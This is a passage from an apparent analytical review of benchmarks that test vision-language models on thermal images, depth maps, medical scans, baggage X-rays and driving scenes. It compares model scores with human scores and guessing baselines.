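| Body part at 10 feet | 0.87 | InternVL3-8B, 0.76 | 2.66 | 0.90 | 1.22 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better than people on six of the seven questions that both answered. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that models "consistently fail" at reasoning about temperature, but that describes most of the open models better than it does Gemini 3 Pro. Size didn't explain the differences. The largest open model, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, had an error of 3.72°C at marked points, compared with 2.88°C for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

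The exception is the comparison of two people, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 74%, ten points below humans. That task had only 155 questions, so chance could move a score of 74% by about seven points either way. Humans ranked the three body parts correctly only 54% of the time, which suggests that the parts often differed too little to order by eye.

Small gaps between models deserve little weight. In a side experiment on prompt wording, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 71% of the FLIR images with a simple prompt, compared with 99% in the main results, and its error at marked points was 4.75°C instead of 2.88°C. Different samples or settings may explain the discrepancy, but it is larger than most of the differences between open models.

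### Fixed answers that look like measurements

Some models sometimes gave the same answer whatever the image showed. InternVL3-8B often answered 11 when it couldn't count the people in a scene. Asked for the temperature of a body part, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes answered 37°C, the normal temperature inside the body, although skin is usually several degrees cooler. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute such answers to language priors, which are the answers a model would give as likely from the words of the question alone.

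When the task is to compare two people, a model can get a moderate score by always giving the same answer. Five quite different models, including BLIP-2, Jina-VLM and Phi-3.5, all scored exactly 39%. The simplest explanation is that they gave the same one-word answer almost every time, and it was correct for 39% of the questions. If so, always giving the opposite answer would score 61%, exactly the score of LLaMA-3.2, the best open model. LLaMA-3.2 may not have always chosen one side, but its score is no evidence that it compared any temperatures.

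A similar calculation gives a baseline for the marked points. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large mistakes than the mean absolute error does, splits into two parts:

RMSE² = bias² + SD²

Bias is the average signed error, and SD is the standard deviation of the errors. BLIP-2's answers were always too low, with a bias of −31.34°C and an SD of 3.35°C. A model that answered roughly zero every time would produce this pattern. If BLIP-2 did that, the variation in its errors came from the true temperatures, which therefore had an SD of about 3.35°C. Always answering with the average true temperature, a little over 31°C, would then give no bias and an RMSE of about 3.35°C.

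Only two of the untrained models did better than the fixed guess, Gemini 3 Pro with an RMSE of 2.77°C and Gemini 3 Flash with 3.00°C. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 3.84°C and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.62°C. If the temperatures roughly follow a bell curve, the fixed guess would have a mean absolute error of about 2.7°C, close to the 2.73°C that people achieved. Beating people on this question is therefore easier than it seems, but Gemini 3 Pro's results are still good evidence that it can match a colour to the scale, because ThermEval marks randomly chosen points with an arrow and nothing in the question suggests the answer.

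The body-part questions are much weaker evidence, because skin temperatures vary less and a plausible guess will be close to correct. ChartGemma, one of the chart models that couldn't tell thermal images from photographs, had errors of 1.20, 1.02 and 1.08°C at the three distances, compared with 1.23, 1.20 and 1.22°C for people. LLaVA-1.5's estimates were too high at every distance, by 3.9°C at the nearest and 5.5°C at the farthest. A fixed answer near normal body temperature would produce this pattern if the measured temperatures fell with distance, as they tend to when a distant nose or forehead covers only a few pixels and blends with its surroundings.

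The most direct test for fixed answers changes the heat and leaves everything else alone. Shrivastava and colleagues raised or lowered the temperature of the forehead, chest or nose in an image by up to three degrees, kept the colour bar as it was, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the temperature again. A model that reads the image would change its answer by the same amount, so its average error would stay about the same. Instead, the error depended on the direction of the change:

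| Change to the body part | −3°C | −2°C | −1°C | +1°C | +2°C | +3°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (°C) | 5.15 | 4.36 | 3.61 | 2.38 | 2.19 | 1.86 |

The model's answers tended to be too high and hardly changed, so they became more accurate as the altered skin temperatures rose. Most of the answers came from a small set of values. The experiment covers only this model and a version of it with extra training. No one ran it on Gemini 3 Pro, where the results would be more interesting.

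Even the best results are too imprecise for some uses, such as detecting a mild fever, which raises body temperature by only about 1°C. In the sixth task, Gemini 3 Pro's average error in estimating a body part's temperature was 1.47°C. The camera itself is accurate only to within 1°C.

### What pairs of images add

In *RGB-Th-Bench*, Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen (2025) showed models a photograph and a thermal image of the same scene together. They collected 29 pairs from industrial sites and homes, including images of electrical transformers, pipes and poorly insulated buildings. They took the pictures themselves or found them in internal documents, so the pictures are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

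Each pair comes with 56 yes-or-no questions, in 14 groups of four that each test one skill. Half of the skills, such as counting objects or saying where they are, involve only the photograph. For the other half, the model gets both images and is told in the prompt that the second is a thermal image of the same scene. Guessing gets 50% of the questions right. Under a stricter score, a model passes a skill on a given pair only if it answers all four questions correctly, which guessing achieves 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴).

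One set of three questions shows why the stricter score is useful. Each question gives a different order of colours and asks whether it runs correctly from cold to hot. Only one order can be right, but GPT-4o answered yes to all three. It gets credit for one correct answer under the ordinary score and fails the skill under the strict one.

GPT-4o was the best of 19 models on the photographs, scoring 84.1% by question and 56.2% by skill, but it fell to 60.9% and 13.8% on the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the best on the pairs, with 67.3% and 17.2%, though it scored only 75.6% and 37.4% on the photographs. GPT-4o refused to answer 28 questions, which were marked wrong. Even if all 28 were about pairs and were marked correct instead, its score by question on the pairs would be 64.3%, still below Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. All but one of the other models also did worse on the pairs than on the photographs.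 The exception, Chameleon-7B, was below chance on both and failed to answer yes or no to 712 of the 1,624 questions.

The seven thermal skills varied considerably:

| Thermal skill (% of questions right) | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Which colours stand for hot and cold | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| How the thermal image lines up with the photograph | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| How hot one object is | 58.6 | 61.2 |
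| Which of several objects is hotter | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Where the warmest areas are | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| Where the coldest areas are | 51.7 | 75.0 |
| Risks and faults | 71.3 | 66.1 |

Each skill has only 116 questions, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about nine points in either direction. Both models' scores are within the range of guessing on questions about how the two images line up, such as whether the thermal image is a close-up of the centre of the photograph or shows a wider view.

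Only paired images can test whether a model can line up a thermal image with a photograph. This matters in practice because an electrician who sees a bright spot in a thermal image needs to know which connection it belongs to, and often only the photograph shows that. Pairs can also help explain a model's mistakes. If a model can't find a tank in the photograph, it may get the tank's temperature wrong for that reason, not because it misread the thermal image. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered all four questions about the temperature of a transformer's parts, but only two of four about where the parts were in the photograph.

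A pair could also show how much the thermal image contributes to an answer. Let s(·, Q) be a model's score on the same questions Q with different images. The contribution is

s(photo and thermal, Q) − s(photo, Q)

Moshtaghi and colleagues included the photograph-only questions to control for the effect of adding a thermal image. But these questions differ from the thermal ones, so the comparison changes both the image and the task, as BenchLMM's did. The control matters because a photograph often suggests the likely answer. Someone who sees copper pipes attached to a boiler can guess that they are hot. A photograph may also show damage or loose wiring, which could be why GPT-4o did best on risks and faults. To measure how much the thermal image helps, researchers would have to ask every thermal question once with the photograph alone and once with both images.

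### What a depth map measures

Two related tests from the Korean institute KAIST cover depth maps. The first, SPARK by Yu and colleagues, has 6,248 questions and includes ordinary colour images for comparison. Some questions test perception, such as what objects are in the image, how many there are and where they are. Others test reasoning about the situation, or knowledge of the sensor, such as why some objects are bright. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice.

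InternVL2-8B's results are typical of the open models. It answered 99.1% of the sensor questions correctly on colour images, but 61.5% on thermal images, 79.9% on depth maps and 82.7% on X-rays. Its perception scores fell less, from 86.5% on colour images to between 73.7% and 81.8% on the other three types. Closed models did better on thermal images, where GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the sensor questions correctly.

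The second test was much harder. Chung, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced it as MS-PR in *Are Vision-Language Models Truly Understanding Multi-vision Sensor?* and later renamed it VS-TDX, where TDX stands for thermal, depth and X-ray. It has about 10,000 questions on 7,000 images from 13 public datasets. The X-rays include both body parts and luggage. ChatGPT and GPT-4o drafted the questions, each with one correct answer and several wrong ones, and human annotators reviewed them. The ten models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores apply to that generation.

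| Model | Perception: thermal | Perception: depth | Perception: X-ray | Sensor: thermal | Sensor: depth | Sensor: X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 73.5 | 70.6 | 69.7 | 33.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 74.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 68.7 | 32.5 | 76.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 44.5 | 72.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 59.8 | 51.3 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.5 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
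| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.7 | 58.6 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.1 | 49.6 |

Perception scores averaged four skills, and counting was the weakest. GPT-4o counted correctly in 55.3% of the thermal questions, 45.8% of the depth questions and 41.0% of the X-ray questions. It did well on the other perception tasks with depth maps, choosing the right general description 90.2% of the time and correctly answering 85.0% of the questions about what was happening in the scene. But it got only a third of the questions about the sensor right.

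In Chung and colleagues' study, people scored 95.1% on a sample of 45 questions, 15 for each kind of image. Models answered the same questions. GPT-4o got 33 right (73.3%), while InternVL2-8B scored 62.2% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 53.3%. With so few questions, GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, which is still well below the human score. The sample mixes easy questions about the scene with hard ones about the sensor, so the human score can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 33.6%.

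### Ignorance or a consistent misreading?

Scores of 33.6% and 19.3% could mean that the models didn't know what a depth map measures and guessed. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k) / m

The template that produced the questions lists three wrong answers and leaves room for more, which suggests four options and a chance level of 25%. GPT-4o's score would then mean that it answered about 11% of the questions correctly without guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B's 19.3% would make k negative, so it must have picked wrong answers more often than random guessing would. With five options, though, random guessing would score 20%, close to Qwen2-VL-7B's result, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model favored wrong answers.

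The design of the wrong answers suggests that models misread the images. The template called for wrong answers that would seem plausible to someone who was puzzled by the picture or knew nothing about the sensor, and for questions that would be difficult for someone who didn't know which sensor took the picture. If a model mistakes a depth map for a photograph, one of the options will therefore usually fit that mistake. Chung and colleagues report that models confuse depth maps with fog or haze. This is understandable if the map shows distant surfaces as pale, because fog also makes distant things look pale in a photograph.

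Results from SPARK support the same explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.8% on SPARK's sensor questions about depth maps and 22.1% on those in VS-TDX. InternVL2-8B fell from 79.9% to 28.7%, and Gemini from 88.4% to 32.5%, though the two tests may have used different versions of Gemini. The models almost certainly had some knowledge of depth maps, since they did so well on SPARK. The tests use different images and questions, but the most likely cause of such a large fall is that the wrong answers in VS-TDX are more tempting. These answers also changed which sensor seemed hardest. InternVL2-8B did better on depth maps than on thermal images in SPARK, but much better on thermal images in VS-TDX.

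GPT-4o also helped write the questions. The drafting prompt named the sensor and explained that depth images show the distance between the sensor and the objects in the scene. With that explanation, ChatGPT and GPT-4o could draft correct answers for the annotators to check. When GPT-4o later took the test, it chose the correct answer only a third of the time. This is further evidence that it had the knowledge it needed but often didn't apply it to the picture.

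Chung and colleagues also tracked the probabilities a model assigned to correct and incorrect answers while they trained it on 600 sensor images. At the start, it assigned higher probabilities to the incorrect answers, which a model guessing at random would not be expected to do. The measurements combine all three sensors, so they don't show how strong this preference was for depth maps alone.

This evidence favours a consistent misreading over simple ignorance, at least for models from 2024. It doesn't show that the models confused near with far, because mistaking a depth map for a foggy photograph is a different error from reading dark as near when it stands for far. To test for a reversed scale, researchers could show a model the same depth map twice, once with its greys inverted, state the convention each time, and ask which of two objects is closer. A model that reads the scale would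 name the same object both times.

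## How well do models read medical scans and X-ray images of luggage?

Most adults can check a model's description of a thermal image, but checking its reading of a CT scan takes a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images. The most informative medical tests therefore give the same images to radiologists and models. Two groups tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, just after Google released it. In one test, it scored at least 26 points below specialists on difficult cases, but in the other, it scored 16 points above the average for newly certified radiologists on a Japanese board exam.

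### Difficult cases and exam questions

The difficult cases come from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025). Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two specialists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 radiographs. A case qualified if both specialists had seen that kind of problem in the previous five years and the image alone was enough to reach a single diagnosis. The team wanted hard cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models read routine scans. A reverse image search found no copies of the images in public datasets.

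Four specialists, four trainees and five models had to name the most specific diagnosis for each image without the patient's history. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. Specialists averaged 83%, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 30%. Longer reasoning didn't help. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-5 scored 25% at the lowest reasoning effort and 26% at the highest, which took six times as long.

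The trainees' result is less certain. Datta and colleagues put it at 45%, but their own breakdown gives trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the three figures by the number of cases gives

(24 × 57 + 13 × 58 + 13 × 53) / 50 ≈ 56

The same sum gives specialists 87% instead of 83%, while GPT-5's figure comes out at 30%, as reported.

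The discrepancy affects how to interpret the November 2025 rerun. On the same 50 cases, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% in a single run through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The title of the team's announcement, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, relies on the 45% figure for trainees. If the trainees really averaged 56%, the model was about level with them. Gemini 3 Pro improved on GPT-5 whichever figure is right.

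The exam questions come from *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026). The team gave four models 327 image questions from four years of the exam, which doctors can take only after at least five years of radiology training. The official answers are not available, so three or more specialists agreed on the reference answers. For the 94 questions from 2025, the team also recruited five radiologists who had just passed the exam. Three months after taking it, they reproduced their answers from memory or notes, and answered the question again if they had forgotten their original answer.

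| Reader | RadLE, 50 difficult cases | Japanese exam, 94 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 72% (range 65% to 83%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% and 57% | 88% |
| GPT-5 (RadLE), GPT-5.1 (exam) | 30% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (RadLE), Opus 4.5 (exam) | 1% | 80% |

The models scored at least 31 points lower on RadLE than on the exam, while radiologists scored higher. Although different radiologists took the two tests, and RadLE's cases suit specialists who can recognise a condition at sight, harder cases can't fully explain the models' drop.

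The format probably explains much of this. The exam lists possible answers, so a model can eliminate some, whereas RadLE requires the exact name of the disease. Exam questions also describe the patient, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 77% of the 2025 questions correctly without the images. The exam is therefore evidence that the model can answer board questions at a specialist's level. RadLE is a better measure of how well the model reads a single image, but only for difficult cases, and radiologists rarely work without a patient history.

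The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the best of the five radiologists was also only five questions (83 correct against 78).

### Scores that count confidence

The laboratory behind RadLE released a larger version in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 asks for a confidence rating with each diagnosis and allows the answer "I don't know". A correct answer earns points in proportion to the stated confidence, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" counts as zero. If a reader stakes w points and is right with probability p, the expected gain is

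p·w − (1 − p)·w = (2p − 1)·w

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the reader is more likely to be right than wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Ignoring partial credit, a reader who always claimed full confidence would need to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists' score and about 69% to match Claude's.

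Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, almost matching the radiologists, but it did not lead on the confidence-weighted score. On that score, which penalizes confident mistakes, even the strongest models remained clearly behind the radiologists. The new cases also differ from the old ones, so the change since 2025 can't be attributed to better models alone.

### Typical errors

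Datta and colleagues read the reasoning GPT-5 produced for its RadLE answers and sorted its mistakes by type. In one case, GPT-5 missed that the tube from the left kidney ballooned where it entered the bladder. It instead reported many cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another, it correctly identified a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, when the injury was to the joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade. It also described the signs of overinflated lungs on a chest radiograph but then called the image normal.

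These examples show how a diagnosis can go wrong at different stages, but the paper doesn't report how often each kind of mistake occurred. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

In the study by Miki and colleagues, two radiologists rated how well each model described the images in the 2025 questions, without knowing which model had written each response. They rated the description as poor in 109 of the 376 responses. Of these, 47 described an abnormality that wasn't there, 37 described a real one incorrectly, 22 missed a real one, and 3 showed no sign of using the image. Gemini 3 Pro had 13 poor descriptions, and the other three models had between 27 and 35 each.

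The models often made such mistakes even when they answered correctly. GPT-5.1 answered 19 of the 94 questions incorrectly but gave 34 poor image descriptions, so at least 15 of its correct answers came with a poor description. One question concerned a pregnant woman with a mass in her left ovary. All four models chose the correct diagnosis, a benign cyst, though two of the five radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 placed the mass on the right side, and neither it nor Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a nodule in the cyst's wall that could have indicated cancer.

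### Naming the scan, detecting a finding and locating it

A single diagnosis score combines at least three tasks: recognising the type of scan and the organ, detecting whether anything is abnormal, and saying where the abnormality is and what it looks like. BenchLMM, the 2023 test, combined questions about organs with questions about diseases in its medical scores.

Current models rarely misidentify the type of scan, and Miki and colleagues found no response that did. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), which covers neurological disorders, reports that models differ far less in recognising such basic details than in diagnosis, and that naming the subtype of a disease is the hardest task for all models. The strongest model depends on the task. GPT-5 Chat was particularly good at recognising MRI settings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led in diagnosis.

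Detection is harder to score because a model can do well by favouring one answer. Two rates separate the possibilities:

sensitivity = share of patients with the finding in whom the model reports it
specificity = share of patients without the finding in whom the model doesn't report it

A model that reports pneumonia in everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

Yan, He and colleagues (2024) addressed such one-sided answers in *Worse than Random?*, which introduced a test called ProbMed. For each image, they paired a question about something present with a question about something absent, and the model had to answer both correctly. The questions covered the type of scan, the organ, whether anything was abnormal, the condition and its position. If a model's two answers are independent, its expected score is

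pair score = sensitivity × specificity

Random yes-or-no guessing gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 20% would average 55% on single questions but 18% on pairs. A model can therefore score below random guessing by giving the same answer to both questions most of the time, even if it has no tendency to report the opposite of what the image shows. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro scored below random guessing on ProbMed's specialised diagnostic questions. These models are now more than two years old, but the weakness that the pairs expose has not disappeared.

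The recent paper *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* tested five medically trained models on chest radiographs from 478 emergency patients. The models wrote reports instead of answering questions in pairs, so the last column of the table is an estimate, the product of the two rates. An opacity is an unusually dense area of the lung, and an effusion is fluid around the lung.

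| Model and finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead, lung opacity | 77.8% | 70.6% | 55% |
| Lingshu, lung opacity | 16.3% | 89.1% | 15% |
| MedGemma, pleural effusion | 71.8% | 75.0% | 54% |
| Lingshu, pleural effusion | 21.3% | 90.2% | 19% |

Lingshu scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on both findings because it seldom reported either. On emphysema, a lung disease that can be subtle on a radiograph, the five models' sensitivity ranged from 2.4% to 20.2%. Their specificity of 95% or more is unimpressive because a model that never reported emphysema would score 100%.

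Locating a finding appears to be harder still. In *ABRA* (2026), ten models operated the kind of viewing software that radiologists use. When they were given the correct annotations and only had to enter them unchanged, their success rates ranged from 0.69 to 1.00. When they had to produce the annotations from the images, the rates fell to between 0.00 and 0.25, with seven of the ten models at 0.03 or below. Since they could mostly work the software, difficulty using it explains little of the drop.

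ABRA also shows that models can be good at one task and poor at another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at grading breast images on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer (0.64), but marked findings successfully only 2% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at marking findings, but scored only 0.18 at grading. A model can give a plausible grade without knowing where the lesion is, particularly if some grades are much more common than others.

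The same pattern appears in endoscopy, where the images are ordinary colour pictures from inside the gut rather than scans. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine systems that research teams had trained to answer endoscopy questions. On average, the systems scored 0.93 on whether a finding was present but 0.50 on where an abnormality was. A model graded the answers without seeing the images, and doctors did not check its grading at scale, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large enough to take seriously. It also suggests that trouble locating abnormalities is not specific to scans.

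### Another hospital, scanner or patient group

A model that reads scans from one hospital well may read scans from another badly. A different scanner, or different settings on the same one, can change the contrast and sharpness of an image. The patients may be older or have different diseases. Even when the images are identical, doctors at one hospital may ask about prognosis while doctors at another ask about organ size.

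A change in how common a disease is can matter even when the model reads every kind of case as well as before. Let π be the share of patients who have a finding. The probability that a positive report is correct is

sensitivity·π / [ sensitivity·π + (1 − specificity)·(1 − π) ]

In the emergency study, 54% of the patients had a lung opacity, and about 75% of AIRead's positive reports were correct. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had one, 23% of its positive reports would be correct if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Both would probably change, because the cases in a clinic are milder.

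The most systematic test of such changes is *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on one part of a medical dataset, then compared results on similar test questions with results on a part that differed in one known respect.

| Dataset | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | CT and MRI images | Radiographs |
| SLAKE | Questions about shape, colour and other features | Questions about organ size |
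| OVQA | Images of the hand, chest and head | Images of the leg |
| OVQA | Questions about abnormalities, conditions and other content | Questions about the organ system |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Male patients | Female patients |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | White patients | Patients of other ethnicities |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Patients over 60 | Patients under 40 |

If P_I is the score on the similar questions and P_O the score on the shifted ones, their measure is

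relative robustness = 1 − (P_I − P_O) / P_I = P_O / P_I

A relative robustness of 100% means that the shift did not reduce performance. The effect of new question types varied widely. On SLAKE, relative robustness was 54% for questions with fixed options and 98% for open questions, while on OVQA it was 94% for fixed options and 63% for open questions. Kahl and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely the new questions resembled those in training. A new type of question is therefore difficult only when the training data contain nothing similar.

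This ratio can be misleading because models can get some answers right by guessing. The fine-tuned models answered about 86% of SLAKE's fixed-option questions correctly on familiar material. A relative robustness of 54% would bring that down to roughly 47% on the new type. If most of these questions have two options, that is no better than guessing.

Relative robustness was above 100% for sex, ethnicity and age, so the models did slightly better on the patient groups they had not trained on. But they answered only about 61% of the fixed-option questions in this dataset correctly to begin with, and similar models trained without the images were only about 11% behind. When models get so little from chest radiographs, a change of patient group can't lower their accuracy much. Kahl and colleagues also say the result might not hold for better models, so it's weak evidence that these models treat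 patient groups equally.

SURE-VQA also compared real shifts with artificial ones. Adding moderate blur, noise or brightness changes to SLAKE's images reduced scores less than switching to radiographs or to questions about organ size. A model that withstands artificial damage to an image may therefore still fail on a new kind of image. But none of the seven settings isolates a change of hospital or scanner. Going from CT to radiographs is a much bigger change than going from one manufacturer's CT scanner to another's, and it also changes the questions.

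Gautam and colleagues report results for the nine endoscopy systems on 500 images from outside the main dataset. The average score changed by only 0.021 on a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, and three systems improved. However, the organisers had chosen the extra images to resemble the original ones, and word overlap barely changes with an error such as "left" for "right". The small change does give some reassurance that the systems had not simply memorised images, which was a concern because one team had found many of the same images in both the training and the test data.

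*CaseScope* (2026) tests much newer models on pathology, which involves images of tissue instead of scans. It draws its cases from two sources, and all four closed models did much worse on one of them:

| Model | Exact diagnosis, Teaching | Exact diagnosis, Atlas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.6% | 37.8% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39.4% | 25.4% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 25.2% | 0.63 |
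| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.3% | 17.8% | 0.59 |

The ratios are very similar, even though the four models differ widely in strength and come from two companies. They would probably vary more if the models had each adapted to one source more than the other. More likely, the Atlas cases are harder, or all four models had seen more material like the Teaching cases. A study would need human scores on both sets to tell these two explanations apart.

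### Medically trained models

The evidence is mixed on whether models with medical training do better than general ones, even though much of the difficulty lies in medical knowledge.

SURE-VQA again offers the cleanest comparison, because it tests two related models, the general LLaVA 1.6 and the medical LLaVA-Med 1.5. After the same fine-tuning, the two models answered equally well on 64% to 90% of questions, depending on the dataset and type of question. LLaVA-Med gave the better answer slightly more often than LLaVA 1.6 on SLAKE and OVQA, but slightly less often on the fixed-option questions about chest radiographs. The fine-tuning may have covered most of what LLaVA-Med had already learned.

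*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested an earlier generation of models, without further fine-tuning, on 180 images under two conditions. The medically trained LLaVA-Med gave the correct diagnosis in 10.6% of its answers and the general model LLaVA in 8.1%. That is a difference of nine answers out of 360, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.0, a stronger general model, scored much higher, at 29.2%. NeuroVLM-Bench also found that medical training improved the recognition of scan details but left models behind the leading general ones in diagnosis.

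The Decoder reports that on RadLE 2.0, the medically trained models, like many open ones, attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Training on datasets in which every image has a definite finding might encourage this, but the article describes no experiment that tests the cause.

The strongest evidence in favour of medical training comes from a company that sells a medically trained model. In June 2026, the Australian company Harrison.ai announced that Harrison.Rad 1.5 had passed the Short Case part of the exam for British radiologists, with a median score of 86.5 against a pass mark of 73.2. According to its press release, *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model That Can Draft Reports* (2026), no other model the company evaluated passed. The company trained the model on about 6 million diagnostic studies, so it may have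 passed because it had more medical data than research models like LLaVA-Med.

However, the company ran the comparison itself, and the choice of measure can favour a specialist model. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest value, 31.9%, on a score that compares findings and diagnoses. It says this may be because the model's responses depart from the format expected of a radiologist, so the score could reflect writing style as well as errors in reading the image. On an older version of the British exam, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed only 24.3% of the full exam sheets. An independent test on unpublished cases, such as RadLE's, would be more convincing.

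Medically trained models also vary widely in ability. Among the five in the emergency study, sensitivity for lung opacity ranged from 16.3% to 77.8%. Narrow programs, which look for particular findings and write no free text, vary similarly from task to task. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives commercial fracture detectors a sensitivity of 87% to 92%, but in one emergency department, such software found only 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions. Medical training is therefore a poor guide to what a model can read, and a hospital would need results for the particular finding it cares about.

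### X-ray images of luggage

Luggage X-rays need far less expertise, because the objects are familiar and only the scanner's way of showing them is new. Most baggage scanners measure the beam at a low energy L and a high energy H. For a single material of thickness t, absorption at each energy is the product of t and a coefficient μ, so dividing one by the other removes the thickness:

R = ln(I₀,L / I_L) / ln(I₀,H / I_H) = μ_L·t / (μ_H·t) = μ_L / μ_H

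The ratio R depends on the material and tends to be higher for heavier elements. Software turns it into a false colour that is unrelated to the colour of the object's surface. Usually, organic material such as food, cloth and plastics is orange, metals like steel are blue, and materials in between are green. Darker shades mean more absorption.

When two objects overlap, the scanner measures their combined absorption:

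R = (μ_L,1·t₁ + μ_L,2·t₂) / (μ_H,1·t₁ + μ_H,2·t₂)

Where two objects overlap in a luggage X-ray, the measured value lies between those of the two materials. A thin steel blade beneath a thick book can therefore shift from blue towards green, although neither material is normally shown in green. Because X-rays pass through objects, a blade under a laptop is still visible, but its outline is mixed with those of the battery and circuit boards. A model has to follow one object's edges through another's, which photographs seldom require.

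Captioned baggage scans can teach a model these rules. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan et al., 2025) trained a vision-language model on captioned scans from an airport security scanner to describe a bag, locate threats and answer questions. It then tested the model on baggage images from other sources and reports that it generalised to them better than earlier models did. This is a harder test than using more images from the same scanner, which would have the same colours and resolution as the training scans.

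Comparing results across collections still doesn't isolate the scanner's effect, because the collections also differ in their bags, prohibited objects and ways of packing. Sending the same bags through two machines would isolate it. To test the effect of colour alone, researchers could display the same measurements in two palettes, much as ThermEval did with thermal images.

Prohibited objects also tend to be far more common in baggage tests than at airports. In BenchLMM, four out of five bags contained one. At a checkpoint where one bag in 1,000 contains a prohibited object, a model that finds 90% of these objects and clears 90% of harmless bags would raise about 111 false alarms for every correct one.

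## How well do models read images from in-vehicle cameras?

A road-facing camera takes ordinary colour pictures, but they can still be hard to read. Darkness, rain and glare hide parts of the road, and the signs that matter may be small and far away. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, an object of width W at distance Z covers about

w = f · W / Z

pixels. For a camera with 1,600 pixels across a 60-degree view, f is about 1,390, so a sign 60 cm wide and 60 m away covers 14 pixels. When Gemma 3 shrinks the picture to 896 pixels across, about 8 remain, just over half the width of one patch. Models that split an image into tiles lose less.

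BenchLMM's road questions asked for the vehicle's next action, so they tested judgement as well as the ability to read the image. Because going straight is usually right, a model could answer some of them correctly without the image. A useful test therefore has to check whether the answers depend on the image.

### Answers without an image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a test called DriveBench. They chose 200 street scenes, recorded by cameras on all sides of a car, from a question set called DriveLM. The 1,261 questions cover perception (such as what another road user is doing), prediction (what it will do next), planning (which actions would be safe) and behaviour (how the car carrying the cameras will steer and how fast it will go). In DriveLM, about 79% of the answers about that car's next move are "going straight", so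 the team picked scenes with a more balanced mix of answers. They also dropped questions that depend heavily on several frames and favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer from a single moment.

GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two open models trained on driving answered the questions with the original images, with images damaged in 15 ways, and with black images. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Perception questions had three options and behaviour questions had four.

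| Model | Perception, original | Perception, black | Behaviour, original | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
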